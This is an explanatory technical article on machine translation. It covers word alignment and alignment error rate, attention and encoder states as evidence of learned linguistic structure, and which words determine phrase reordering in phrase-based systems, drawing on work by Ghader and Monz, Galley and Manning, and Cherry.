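# What attention weights and encoder states in neural machine translation reveal about learned linguistic information

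## How phrase-based and neural systems translate a sentence

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language (the source) into another (the target). Statistical systems, which IBM researchers pioneered around 1990, learn to translate from a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences with their translations. Two designs have dominated since then. Phrase-based systems, the state of the art for more than a decade, store short word sequences with their translations and assemble new sentences from them. Neural systems, which had overtaken phrase-based systems on public benchmarks by 2016, compute the translation in a single large network whose numerical parameters are all trained together.

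The move from phrase-based to neural systems improved translations but made them harder to explain. A phrase-based system has separate components for word choice, word order and fluency, so an engineer can inspect each one. However, *An Empirical Analysis of Phrase-based and Neural Machine Translation* (Ghader, 2020) points out that researchers never fully understood even the ordering component. In a neural system, the reasons for a word choice are "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values", according to *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017).

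Developers normally train a neural translation network on sentence pairs, without labels for nouns, subjects, word senses or other linguistic information. *Linguistic Input Features Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes an exception, a system with linguistic features added to its input. Even without labels, a network that translates German well has to put verbs in the right position and choose between the senses of a word, so it is reasonable to suspect that it has learned something like grammar. Researchers have looked for this mainly in the encoder states, which are the vectors for the source words, and in the attention weights, which set how much each vector contributes to an output word. This section describes the phrase-based system first because it starts from word alignment, which researchers later used as a standard for judging attention.

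### Word alignment and its error rate

A word alignment is a set of links between the words of a source sentence and the words of its translation. *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models* (Och and Ney, 2003) defines it as any subset of the possible pairs (j, i), where j is a source position and i is a target position. A word can therefore have one link, several, or none.

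People disagree about many links. German *es gibt* is literally "it gives" but means "there is", and neither German word clearly corresponds to *there*. Och and Ney therefore asked annotators to mark links as sure (S) where the correspondence is unambiguous, and as possible (P) for idioms, free translations and function words without a counterpart. Every sure link also counts as possible. Typically two people annotate each sentence and then review their disagreements. In the final reference, a link is sure only if both marked it as sure, and possible if either marked it as possible.

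Let A be the set of links that a program proposes, and let vertical bars stand for the number of links in a set. The alignment error rate (AER) is then

AER = 1 − (|A∩S| + |A∩P|) / (|A| + |S|)

For example, annotators aligning *es gibt ein neues Netzwerk* with "there is a new network" might mark three sure links (*ein*–a, *neues*–new, *Netzwerk*–network) and four possible ones, which join *es* and *gibt* each to both "there" and "is". A program then proposes five links: *es*–there, *gibt*–is, *ein*–a, *neues*–new and, wrongly, *Netzwerk*–new. Two of the five are in S and four are in P, which includes S, so AER = 1 − (2 + 4)/(5 + 3) = 0.25. The rate would be 0 if the program linked *Netzwerk* to "network" instead, or if it proposed only the three sure links.

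So a program can score perfectly with or without the possible links, but including them reduces how much its mistakes affect the score. If the program makes the same error with *Netzwerk* but leaves out the two possible links for *es gibt*, its AER rises to 1 − (2 + 2)/(3 + 3) = 0.33.

Och and Ney trained on about 34,000 German–English sentence pairs from spoken dialogues about appointments and travel. Aligning words with a simple measure of how often they occur together gave an alignment error rate (AER) of 29.0%, while their best statistical model gave 5.7%. On 1.47 million French–English sentence pairs from parliamentary debates, the best model reached 8.7%.

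None of these programs needs hand-made alignments for training. A statistical aligner starts with a rough guess about which words correspond, counts how often each pair of words goes together under that guess, revises the guess from the counts, and repeats. The usual models allow each source word only one target word, so *Zahnarzttermin* ("dentist's appointment") can be linked to "dentist's" or "appointment" but not both. To fix this, engineers run the aligner in both directions and merge the results. The links found in both directions are few and reliable, so a common method starts with those and adds neighbouring links found in only one direction. GIZA++, the standard tool for this, remained the state of the art well into the 2010s, according to *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022).

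### From alignments to phrase pairs

The next step cuts the aligned sentences into phrase pairs. A "phrase" here is any run of consecutive words, not necessarily a grammatical unit. In *The Alignment Template Approach to Statistical Machine Translation*, Och and Ney (2004) define a source run and a target run as a pair if at least one link joins them and no word in either run has a link to a word outside the pair.

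One example is *ein neues Netzwerk aufbauen*, "set up a new network", where *aufbauen* corresponds to "set up". Both *neues Netzwerk* / "new network" and the whole expression are valid phrase pairs, but *Netzwerk aufbauen* cannot form one. It is linked to "set", "up" and "network", and the shortest English run containing those three words also includes "a" and "new", which are linked to German words outside the phrase. The full pair records that the German verb comes last and the English verb first, so the table of phrase pairs contains some information about word order without any rule about verbs.

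The system then estimates the probability of a translation by dividing the number of times the phrase pair occurs by the number of times the source phrase occurs in any pair. *Statistical Machine Translation*, a set of lecture slides by Koehn (2007), includes a table of translations for the German phrase *den Vorschlag*, with probabilities of 0.6227 for "the proposal", 0.1068 for "'s proposal", 0.0250 for "the idea" and, far down the list, 0.0068 for "it".

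Many of the phrases in these pairs are not constituents. A constituent is a group of words that forms one unit in the structure of a sentence, such as "a new network". "House the" and *es gibt* are not constituents. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) tested a system that kept only pairs in which both sides are constituents. This filter removed more than 80% of the pairs and lowered BLEU scores at every corpus size from 10,000 to 320,000 sentence pairs. Keeping all the pairs and giving constituents extra weight brought no significant gain. BLEU measures how many of the output's one- to four-word sequences also occur in human reference translations, with a penalty for output that is too short. Scores range from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and higher is better.

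That result means a unit can be useful for translation without being a unit of grammar. The same experiments showed that more accurate word alignment models had little effect on translation quality. AER measures how closely a system's alignments match those of human annotators, and translation can improve without a closer match.

### Choosing among translations

To translate a new sentence, a phrase-based system picks a stretch of source words, appends one of its stored translations to the output, marks the stretch as done, and goes on until no source word is left. It builds many partial translations side by side and drops the weak ones, a procedure known as beam search. A log-linear model ranks the candidates:

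score(e, f) = λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + … + λₘhₘ(e, f)

Here f is the source sentence and e is a candidate translation. Each feature function h is typically the logarithm of a probability from one component, and each λ is that component's weight. The phrase table supplies some of the features. A language model supplies another by estimating the probability of each target word from the few words before it, which favours fluent output. A reordering model scores the order of the phrases. Better versions do this by predicting each phrase's orientation relative to its neighbour.

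Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, fitted the weights on a small set of development sentences. This raised BLEU on German–English dialogues from 43.9, with every weight at 1, to 49.7. The fitted values were 2.33 for the phrase component, 0.86 for the language model, 0.58 for a word lexicon and 0.22 for the alignment model, which governs the order of the phrases. Much as with attention weights, a low value doesn't establish that a component matters little. The components produce scores of different sizes, and a small weight on a large score can still decide the outcome.

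### The encoder-decoder, step by step

A neural translation system has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. Before encoding, a program splits the text into tokens. Most systems since about 2016 use subword units, which are word fragments frequent enough to be included in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Koehn and Knowles give the example of *choreographiertes* ("choreographed"), which is split into *chore*, *ograph* and *iertes*. These splits may differ from the ones a linguist would make. Each fragment has its own encoder state, so a researcher studying what a network represents about a word must first decide which fragment's state to examine, or how to combine the states.

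Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a learned vector of several hundred numbers or more, which is the same wherever the token occurs. The encoder uses these embeddings to compute a vector for each source token, called an encoder state, that also depends on the token's context. For example, "bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "bank loan" but different encoder states.

The decoder produces one token at a time. At each step it has a decoder state s, a vector computed from the output so far. The simplest version of what happens next comes from Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*:

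1. Score each encoder state hⱼ by its dot product with s: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.
2. Turn the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, αⱼ = exp(s·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(s·hₖ). Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1.
3. Add up the encoder states in these proportions. The result, c = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, is the context vector.
4. Combine c with s and compute a probability for every token in the target vocabulary, p = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁[c; s])). W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, [c; s] is the two vectors end to end, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1.

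In an example small enough to check by hand, the source is *das neue Netzwerk*, the decoder has produced "the new", and the next word should be "network". Each vector has two entries (the real ones in this system had 1,000), and s = (0.5, 1).

| Source word | Encoder state | Dot product with s | exp | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *das* | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.10 |
| *neue* | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.16 |
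| *Netzwerk* | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.74 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 16.55, gives the weights. The context vector is 0.10 × (1, 0) + 0.16 × (0, 1) + 0.74 × (1, 2) = (0.84, 1.64), which lies close to the state for *Netzwerk*.

The 0.74 in the last row is the weight on the encoder state for *Netzwerk*, and that state may already contain information about *das* and *neue*. The weight therefore doesn't mean that the output word is 74% a translation of *Netzwerk*. The softmax also never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every source word contributes something to every output word.

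Training adjusts the embeddings and all the matrices to raise the probability of the human translation, word by word. The training objective doesn't include alignment. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which introduced attention to the field, describes an advantage of this. Its system translated "the man" as *l'homme*. A strict word-to-word alignment links "the" to *l'* and "man" to *homme*, but the choice between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* depends on the noun. With soft weights, the vectors for both English words can influence the choice of article. So when attention differs from a human alignment, the difference may be an error or useful context, and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

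### Recurrent encoders and transformers

The first neural systems of this kind had no attention, so their encoder had to compress the whole sentence into one fixed-length vector, which worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues trained both versions on English–French sentences of up to 50 words and measured a BLEU score of 17.82 without attention and 26.75 with it. The phrase-based system Moses scored higher than both, at 33.30. On sentences without unknown words, a neural model trained for longer scored slightly higher than Moses, at 36.15 against 35.63.

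Which design translated better depended on the amount of training data. Koehn and Knowles compared the two on English–Spanish. With the full corpus of 385.7 million English words, the neural system scored 31.1 BLEU and the phrase-based system 28.4. With a thousandth of the corpus, the neural system scored only 1.6 and the phrase-based system 16.4.

These encoders were recurrent networks, which process tokens in order and compute each state from the current embedding and the previous state. They usually do this with LSTM or GRU units, whose gates control how much of the old state is kept. If the network runs in only one direction, the state for *das* can contain nothing about *Netzwerk*, which comes later. Bahdanau and colleagues used a bidirectional encoder, which adds a second network that reads the sentence from end to beginning. Each encoder state joins the two networks' vectors, with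 1,000 numbers from each, and so covers the words on both sides. Luong and colleagues used a single direction with four stacked layers, but fed in the English source backwards, so each state covers a word and the words that follow it in the original sentence. A test of whether a state contains grammatical information must first check that the state could depend on the necessary words.

The transformer, from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, drops recurrence and moves information between positions by attention alone. Learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, these enter the formula

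Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The steps are the familiar ones: dot products of queries with keys, a softmax, a weighted sum of values. In self-attention all three come from the same sequence, so that each source token's new vector draws on every other source token. In cross-attention the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values from the encoder states.

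The dot products are divided by √dₖ because they tend to be large when the vectors are long. Without this scaling, the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position, and training would barely progress. Scaling also changes the weights that an analyst later reads. Dividing the three scores in the worked example by √2 changes the weights to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.63, which keeps the ranking the same but makes the attention look noticeably less focused.

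Each transformer layer runs several of these attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with 64-entry keys in each of six encoder and six decoder layers, and represented each token with 512 numbers between layers. Cross-attention alone yields 48 sets of weights for every output token, so an analyst who wants to compare "the attention" with a word alignment has to pick a head, pick a layer, or average the weights. Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so the model adds to each embedding a vector that encodes the token's position. Encoder states can draw on the whole sentence in both directions. In the decoder, a mask blocks attention to later output positions, because the system hasn't produced those words yet when it translates.

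Decoder-only large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, have no separate encoder and no cross-attention. The source sentence and its translation form one sequence, and masked self-attention connects them. The nearest equivalents to encoder states are the vectors at the source positions in a chosen layer. As in a one-directional recurrent encoder, each vector contains no information about the words to its right.

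### What would count as evidence

Vaswani and colleagues thought that many of their model's attention heads behaved in ways related to sentence structure, and they supported this with pictures of example sentences. Such pictures can suggest a hypothesis, but a head that links verbs to their objects in three sentences may not do so in the next thousand.

Researchers also use two kinds of linguistic labels that the network was never given: parts of speech and dependency relations. A part of speech is a word's grammatical class, such as noun or verb. A dependency relation links a word to the word it modifies or completes. In "a new network", for example, "new" depends on "network". With a labeled corpus, they can count how often an attention head gives its largest weight to the word linked by a dependency relation, or train a probing classifier to predict a label from the encoder state.

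A high score in such a test is hard to interpret because the word's embedding may be enough for a correct guess. *Netzwerk*, for example, is a noun in practically every sentence, so a classifier can label it correctly even if the encoder added nothing. The informative figure is the gain over a baseline that has only the embedding. Even a clear gain does not show that the decoder uses what the classifier found. Testing that requires altering the weights or the states and checking whether the translation changes. Reading attention as an explanation raises the same difficulty, which is discussed there as a question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output.

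## Which words decide the order of phrases in phrase-based translation

The reordering model of a phrase-based system is a separate table of probabilities, so researchers have been able to find out which words inside a phrase determine where the phrase goes by replacing the table and checking whether the translation changes. Word order was the main subject of at least 10% of the papers on statistical translation in 2014, according to *A Survey of Word Reordering in Statistical Machine Translation* (Bisazza and Federico, 2015). The results also matter for the study of neural systems, where Ghader considers attention the component closest in function to a reordering model.

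### From distance to orientation

The first phrase-based systems had only a distance penalty for word order. After translating one source phrase, the system picks another, and the jump between the two is

jump = |start of the new phrase − end of the previous phrase − 1|

where start and end are word positions in the source sentence. Going straight on to the next word is a jump of 0. The system multiplies the candidate's score by α^jump, with α between 0 and 1, so longer jumps cost more.

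One Arabic news sentence in the survey begins with the verb for "renewed", followed by a five-word subject, "the Moroccan monarch King Mohamed VI". English needs the subject first. The system therefore skips the verb (a jump of 1), translates the subject in two phrases (a jump of 0 between them), goes back to the verb (a jump of 6) and then moves forward to the object (a jump of 5). The jumps total 12, so an ordinary, correct translation receives a penalty of α¹², while keeping the Arabic order would bring no penalty. Most systems also forbid jumps above a fixed limit, both to save time and because their other components cannot reliably choose among so many orders. A limit of five words would rule out the jump of 6 that the correct translation needs.

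The reordering penalty is the same for all words, although some move much more than others. For example, a verb should typically move to the end of the clause in translation from English to Japanese (Galley and Manning, 2008, *A Simple and Effective Hierarchical Phrase Reordering Model*). The language model can give a fluent order a higher score, but it typically covers only four or five words at a time.

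Tillmann's *A Unigram Orientation Model for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004) tests how well a language model alone can control phrase order in Arabic–English translation. The first system kept the source order throughout. The second could swap neighbouring phrases, with only a trigram language model to control the swaps, and it translated worse than the first. The third added counts of how often each phrase pair swaps, and its BLEU score was significantly higher than that of the first.

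To collect these counts, Tillmann checked, for each phrase pair in the word-aligned training data, whether the preceding English phrase lay directly to its left or directly to its right in the Arabic. A neighbour on the right means that the two phrases swap places. The pair for "exhibition" had 97 swaps and 32 cases in the original order, "said" had 872 and 801, and "suggested" had 356 and 729. The model mostly affected nouns and verbs, which makes sense because Arabic often puts the verb before its subject and the adjective after its noun.

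Later systems, among them the one that Koehn, Axelrod and colleagues (2005), in *Edinburgh System Description for the 2005 IWSLT Speech Translation Evaluation*, entered in a speech translation contest, developed this into the lexicalized reordering model. The common four-way version distinguishes these orientations of a phrase relative to the one translated before it:

- monotone: it directly follows the previous phrase in the source sentence;
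- swap: it directly precedes it;
- discontinuous right: it comes later in the source, with a gap in between;
- discontinuous left: it comes earlier, with a gap in between.

The model estimates the probability of an orientation o for a source phrase f and its translation e by relative frequency:

P(o | f, e) = C(o, f, e) / Σₒ′ C(o′, f, e)

C is the number of times the phrase pair occurs with that orientation in the training data. A second set of probabilities covers the orientation relative to the next phrase. *Improved Reordering for Phrase-Based Translation using Sparse Features* (Cherry, 2013) reports that the Edinburgh researchers also tried conditioning on the source phrase alone or the target phrase alone, and that the full pair generally worked best. This was an early hint that the words in both languages carry information about order, but it doesn't show which words do.

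### Merging neighbours first

The lexicalized model compares each phrase with only one neighbour, so its labels depend on how the system splits the sentence into phrases. Galley and Manning use the example "the development and progress of the region", where the Chinese puts "of the region" first. If the system translates "the development" and "and progress" as separate phrases, the model labels "of the region" discontinuous, because it isn't adjacent to "and progress" in the Chinese. Without "and progress", the model labels the same phrase a swap, although the structure of the expression has hardly changed.

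Their hierarchical model merges adjacent phrases before it assigns a label. The decoder keeps a stack of the source stretches it has translated. Each new phrase goes on top, and whenever the two topmost stretches are adjacent in the source, the decoder joins them into one. It then determines the orientation of the next phrase relative to the whole stretch on top. Applied to the Arabic sentence, the two models give different labels to the verb and the object:

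| English phrase | Arabic words | Jump | Lexicalized model | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Moroccan monarch | 2–3 | 1 | discontinuous right | discontinuous right |
| King Mohamed VI | 4–6 | 0 | monotone | monotone |
| renewed | 1 | 6 | discontinuous left | swap |
| his support | 7–8 | 5 | discontinuous right | monotone |

When the verb comes up, the stack holds words 2–6 as one stretch, and the verb directly precedes it. Adding the verb extends the stretch to words 1–6, and "his support" directly follows it. The hierarchical labels describe what a linguist would call the verb and subject changing places.

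On 12 million words of Chinese–English data, 61% of phrases were discontinuous when the model used only the neighbouring phrase, and 41% were with merging. Merging also raised the estimated probability of a swap from 0.030 to 0.395 for the Chinese equivalent of ", he said", which can come before or after the quoted clause. On one Chinese–English test set, Galley and Manning measured BLEU scores of 29.75 without a lexicalized model, 31.23 with the neighbour-only model, 32.20 with the hierarchical model and 32.85 with both. Their decoder ran only 1.35 times slower.

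Like phrase pairs, the merged stretches need not be constituents. In one output, the decoder merged the words from "hold" to "issue" in "hold consultations with Iran on this issue in the near future". These words are not a complete verb phrase, but merging them was necessary for the model to label "in the near future" as a swap.

### Too few examples of most phrases

Merging changes the labels, but the model still conditions on the exact phrase pair. Most phrase pairs are rare, and more than 92% of those in Cherry's corpus of 1.5 million Arabic–English sentence pairs occurred exactly once. For a pair seen once, relative frequency gives the observed orientation a probability of 1 and the others 0. Because the log-linear model uses the logarithm of these probabilities, a zero would rule out an orientation entirely.

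Engineers therefore smooth the estimates. The original method, Dirichlet smoothing, mixes the counts for the pair with the distribution over all pairs:

P(o | f, e) = (C(o, f, e) + σP(o)) / (Σₒ′ C(o′, f, e) + σ)

This is equivalent to adding σ imaginary observations, divided among the orientations in their general proportions, P(o). During training, σ and P(o) are set to the values that make the observed data most likely.

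Recursive MAP smoothing (MAP stands for maximum a posteriori) replaces the general distribution with more specific ones. With C for the corresponding counts and a single constant α, the version in Cherry's paper is

P(o | f, e) = (C(o, f, e) + αPₛ(o | f) + αPₜ(o | e)) / (C(f, e) + 2α)

Pₛ(o | f) = (C(o, f) + αP(o)) / (C(f) + α)

P(o) = (C(o) + α/3) / (C + α)

Pₛ pools all translations of the source phrase, and Pₜ uses a formula of the same form to pool all sources of the target phrase. Both fall back on the general distribution, which falls back on equal probabilities for the three orientations. Cherry set α to 10 throughout and found that the exact value made little difference.

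Neither method makes use of the resemblance between phrases. In 2016, Ghader and Monz, in *Which Words Matter in Defining Phrase Reorderings in Statistical Machine Translation?*, illustrated this with three Chinese phrases and their translations:

| Phrase | Occurrences | Smoothing | Monotone | Swap | Disc. left | Disc. right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chinese government | 2,834 | Dirichlet | 0.216 | 0.034 | 0.315 | 0.433 |
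| japanese government | 580 | Dirichlet | 0.157 | 0.039 | 0.299 | 0.503 |
| nepalese government | 11 | Dirichlet | 0.525 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.370 |
| nepalese government | 11 | Recursive MAP | 0.400 | 0.009 | 0.202 | 0.388 |

The three phrases have the same structure and nearly the same meaning, so one would expect them to move the same way. Recursive MAP brings the rare phrase somewhat closer to the others, but the 2,834 examples of "chinese government" still do not help with "nepalese government".

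The table doesn't confirm this expectation, though it is plausible. The Dirichlet figures for "nepalese government" fit raw counts of six monotone, one discontinuous left and four discontinuous right. If the phrase had the same monotone rate as "chinese government", six or more of its eleven occurrences would be monotone by chance less than 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the occurrences are independent, which they rarely are in news text, and Ghader and Monz presumably picked a striking example. The two phrases may still differ in how they are reordered, and every method that pools similar phrases would erase that difference.

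### Border words and exposed heads

Pooling phrases requires deciding which words to keep. In 2006, Nagata and colleagues proposed using the first and last words of a phrase, and replacing words with part-of-speech tags or automatically learned word classes. Ghader notes that they gave no argument or evidence for choosing those two words.

Ghader and Monz first tested a graded version of the same idea, in which words matter more the closer they are to the border. They borrowed it from language models, which estimate a word's probability after a rare long history from its probability after a shorter one. For the orientation relative to the next phrase, a shortened phrase pair must satisfy the usual alignment conditions and end with the original's last target word, because the next phrase attaches there. "nepalese government" can thus shrink to "government" but not to "nepalese".

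Shortening a phrase sometimes changes its orientation. Suppose a phrase has three source words and its last English word translates the middle one. One word separates the middle word from a phrase that directly follows all three, so the orientation changes from monotone for the full phrase to discontinuous right for the shortened one.

Ghader and Monz combined the distributions in two ways. Their "BackOff" model takes a weighted average over the full phrase pair and all its permitted shortenings, with weights fitted on held-out data. The weights depend only on the lengths of the phrases, so the shortenings count as much for a pair seen 3,000 times as for one seen three times. "RecursiveBackOff" corrects this by treating the distribution of the longest permitted shortening as ten imaginary observations, which strongly affect the estimate for a rare pair but barely change it for a common one.

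The other approach uses a dependency parse, an analysis of the dependency relations in a sentence, to choose the phrase's exposed heads. An exposed head is a word inside the phrase that depends on a word outside it or is the root of the sentence. In "the chinese government announced", "chinese" depends on "government" and "government" depends on "announced", so the exposed head of "chinese government" is "government". Researchers had already used exposed heads to predict the next word in language models, and it is reasonable to expect them to matter for order too, since they connect the phrase to the rest of the sentence.

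Ghader and Monz parsed both sides of the training corpus automatically, kept the exposed heads, and generalized the other words in one of three ways. In a standard parse, the only exposed head of "signing a free trade agreement" is "signing", which gives:

- tagging: "signing" followed by the tags for an article, an adjective and two nouns;
- merging: "signing" followed by one placeholder, however many words it stands for;
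- deleting: "signing" alone.

They then counted orientations for the generalized pairs. A phrase can have different exposed heads in different sentences, and parsing an unfinished translation is hard, so the system always uses the most probable generalization for each pair.

A fourth version uses the deleted form only as a prior. It is Dirichlet smoothing with the general distribution P(o) replaced by the distribution of the generalized pair (f_G, e_G):

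P(o | f, e) = (C(o, f, e) + σP(o | f_G, e_G)) / (Σₒ′ C(o′, f, e) + σ)

Common phrase pairs keep roughly the distribution they had, and rare ones move towards that of their exposed heads.

### Results on Chinese–English news

The training corpus had 937,000 Chinese–English sentence pairs, with 22.3 million Chinese and 25.9 million English words. Ghader and Monz tuned the systems on 1,788 sentences and tested them on two sets totaling 2,263 news sentences. Their strong baseline used both the lexicalized and the hierarchical reordering model, with four orientations, Dirichlet smoothing and a language model trained on 1.6 billion tokens. The other systems differed from it only in their reordering probabilities.

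Besides BLEU, they reported two measures that respond more directly to word order. Translation error rate (TER) is based on the number of edits that turn the output into a reference translation, where moving a block of words counts as one edit. Lower is better. RIBES matches the words of the output with those of the reference and computes how well the two orders correlate, and higher is better. On the two test sets combined, Ghader and Monz obtained these scores:

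| Reordering model | BLEU | TER | RIBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.84 | 58.62 | 79.24 |
| Tags of first and last words (Nagata and colleagues) | 32.87 | 58.66 | 79.11 |
| BackOff | 33.00 | 58.69 | 79.07 |
| RecursiveBackOff | 33.05 | 58.65 | 79.28 |
| Exposed heads, others tagged | 33.04 | 58.53 | 79.26 |
| Exposed heads, others merged | 33.04 | 58.35 | 79.43 |
| Exposed heads, others deleted | 33.11 | 58.32 | 79.34 |
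| Exposed heads, others deleted, as prior | 33.20 | 58.25 | 79.35 |

The last system beat the baseline by 0.36 BLEU and 0.37 TER, both significant at the 1% level. The improvement for BackOff was not significant, and the tags of the first and last words made practically no difference.

Ghader and Monz conclude that the exposed heads largely determine how a phrase moves and that most other words have "negligible influence". Their best evidence is the system that deletes the other words. It has no separate probabilities for "chinese government" and "nepalese government", yet it translates slightly better than a system that has them.

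But deletion both removes any information the deleted words carry about order and pools the counts of many rare phrases. The net gain of 0.27 BLEU means that pooling helped more than any lost information hurt, so the deleted words may still be informative. The system that uses the deleted form only as a prior scored another 0.09 higher. This small difference is what we would expect if the deleted words carry some information that the model can use once a phrase is common enough.

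Some of the gain may also come from one-word phrases rather than from choosing the right words in long ones. Of the rare phrase pairs (fewer than ten occurrences) that the baseline used on one test set, 41% had a single word on each side. Most of the models leave a one-word phrase unchanged because it has nothing to shorten, tag or merge. Deletion does affect it, because "a new agreement" and "the agreement" both reduce to "agreement", so their counts contribute to the estimate for the single word. Ghader and Monz attribute part of the smoothed deletion model's advantage to these one-word phrases.

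### One training example outvoted

One of the test sentences reports that Tokyo and Seoul hoped to sign a free trade agreement by the end of 2005. The Chinese puts the date before the verb. A good English translation therefore has to skip the date, translate "signing a free trade agreement", and then go back, which makes the phrase discontinuous right relative to the one before it. The phrase pair had occurred only once in training, in the opposite orientation:

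| | Monotone | Swap | Disc. left | Disc. right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline probability | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| With exposed-head prior | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

In the baseline, σ is about 0.75, so the single observation outweighs the prior and discontinuous left is the most probable orientation. In the new model, the only observed orientation has a probability of 0.30, which is possible only if σ is greater than 2. The prior therefore outweighs the observation, and it favours the correct orientation for the sentence.

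The baseline's output ended in "before the end of the signing of a free trade agreement". The new system produced "signing a free trade agreement before the end of 2005", which has the right order and meaning. But the probabilities for the preceding phrases had changed too. The probability of a monotone orientation for "in the hope" rose from 0.10 to 0.28, and "of" became more likely to precede a jump to the right. All of these changes together produced the better sentence, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the one phrase.

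A second example from the thesis is even weaker evidence about order. The baseline translated the sentence as Russia accusing someone "of meddling in the affairs of the western and eastern europe", while the new system correctly had Russia accusing the West. Ghader explains that the new probabilities led the decoder to replace "meddling in the" with "intervention in the", which put "western" in the right place. The change in the reordering model had therefore changed the choice of words, and a BLEU score does not separate improvements in word choice from improvements in order.

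### How well the scores support exposed heads

The gains are small. Galley and Manning's hierarchical model had improved on the neighbour-only model by about one BLEU point on one of their Chinese–English test sets, roughly three times as much. A small gain is expected over a strong baseline and can still be real, but the claim that exposed heads matter more than border words depends on even smaller differences. The deletion model leads RecursiveBackOff by only 0.06 BLEU on the combined sets and trails it on the larger test set, 33.26 to 33.34. The evidence for exposed heads is clearer in TER, at 58.32 against 58.65.

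The two approaches also combine their counts by different formulas, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of words. A fairer test would keep only the last word of each phrase, use it as a prior in the same way, and compare the result with the exposed-head prior. Even then the two would often agree, since the exposed head is frequently the first or last word of the phrase, like "government" in "chinese government" or "signing" in "signing a free trade agreement".

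All of these results come from translating Chinese news into English. Bisazza and Federico found that no reordering method was clearly the best across language pairs, and that the kinds of reordering differ from pair to pair. Exposed heads might matter more in Arabic, where the verb often has to cross its whole subject, or less in a pair where most changes are between neighbouring words. Using exposed heads also requires a parser for both languages, and parsing errors lower the method's score regardless of how much heads matter.

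Ghader and Monz inferred the importance of words from translation scores. They did not report how accurately each model predicts the orientation of phrases in new sentences. A more direct test would compare the probabilities that each model gives to the correct orientations in held-out aligned sentences.

Cherry had carried out such a test three years earlier with different models. He measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out Arabic–English sentence pairs. Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to the orientations that actually occur. It was not a useful predictor of BLEU, and Cherry suspected that it depends too heavily on rare phrases. Whether these words predict orientation is therefore a separate question from whether they help translation, and Ghader and Monz have evidence that they help translation.

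### Cherry's sparse features

Cherry's own solution for rare phrases keeps the border words but trains the model differently. He compared two ways of using these words. The first was a maximum entropy model, a classifier that weights each feature and turns the weighted sums into probabilities. Its features included the full phrases, their first and last words, and the classes of those words, taken from an automatic clustering into 50 groups. Cherry trained it to reproduce the orientations in the word-aligned corpus.

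The second method adds a few thousand features directly to the log-linear model that ranks translations. Each is a yes-or-no property, such as "the first source word belongs to class 12 and the orientation is swap". Cherry called them sparse because only a few apply to any one phrase. They cover the first and last words of the new phrase, words at the edges of the stretch on top of the stack, and any words skipped in between. To limit the number of features, he used only the 80 most frequent words of each language, plus clusterings into 20 and 50 classes. He trained their weights on fewer than 2,000 development sentences rather than on the aligned corpus. The tuning program adjusted the weights to raise BLEU, and the decoder produced new translations as they changed.

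| Reordering model | Chinese–English, set 1 | Chinese–English, set 2 | Arabic–English, set 1 | Arabic–English, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty only | 32.0 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Lexicalized | 33.3 | 27.4 | 42.6 | 45.2 |
| Hierarchical | 34.2 | 28.0 | 42.9 | 45.5 |
| Hierarchical + maximum entropy | 34.3 | 28.1 | 42.9 | 45.6 |
| Hierarchical + sparse features | 35.4 | 29.0 | 44.6 | 47.3 |

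The maximum entropy model added almost nothing, while the sparse features added between 1.0 and 1.8 BLEU. The difference persisted when Cherry gave both methods the same features, limited to the first and last words of the phrase. The average Arabic–English score was then 44.2 for the maximum entropy model and 46.0 for the sparse-feature method. The same words therefore appeared to help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how he trained their weights. This is a serious problem for any ranking of words by their effect on BLEU, including the comparison between exposed heads and borders.

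Cherry also varied the amount of training data for the reordering models. The maximum entropy model helped substantially with fewer than 150,000 sentence pairs, but its advantage disappeared as the corpus grew to 1.5 million. He concluded that smoothing is not a major concern with millions of sentence pairs. Ghader and Monz, with 937,000 pairs, still found a small gain from smoothing. Their result may reflect better chosen words, a different language pair or a smaller corpus. Repeating the experiment with several corpus sizes would help to separate these explanations.

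Cherry tested which words mattered by including one group of sparse features at a time. On the two Arabic–English sets, the average score was 44.2 without the features and 46.0 with all 3,588. Features of the new phrase alone reached 45.9, features of the stretch on top of the stack 45.2, and features of the skipped words 44.4. Most of the useful information was therefore at the borders of the new phrase. The 50 word classes alone gave 45.8, the same as the 80 frequent words, so exact words weren't necessary. The full feature set was also far smaller than the hierarchical model in the same system, which stored about 530 million probabilities.

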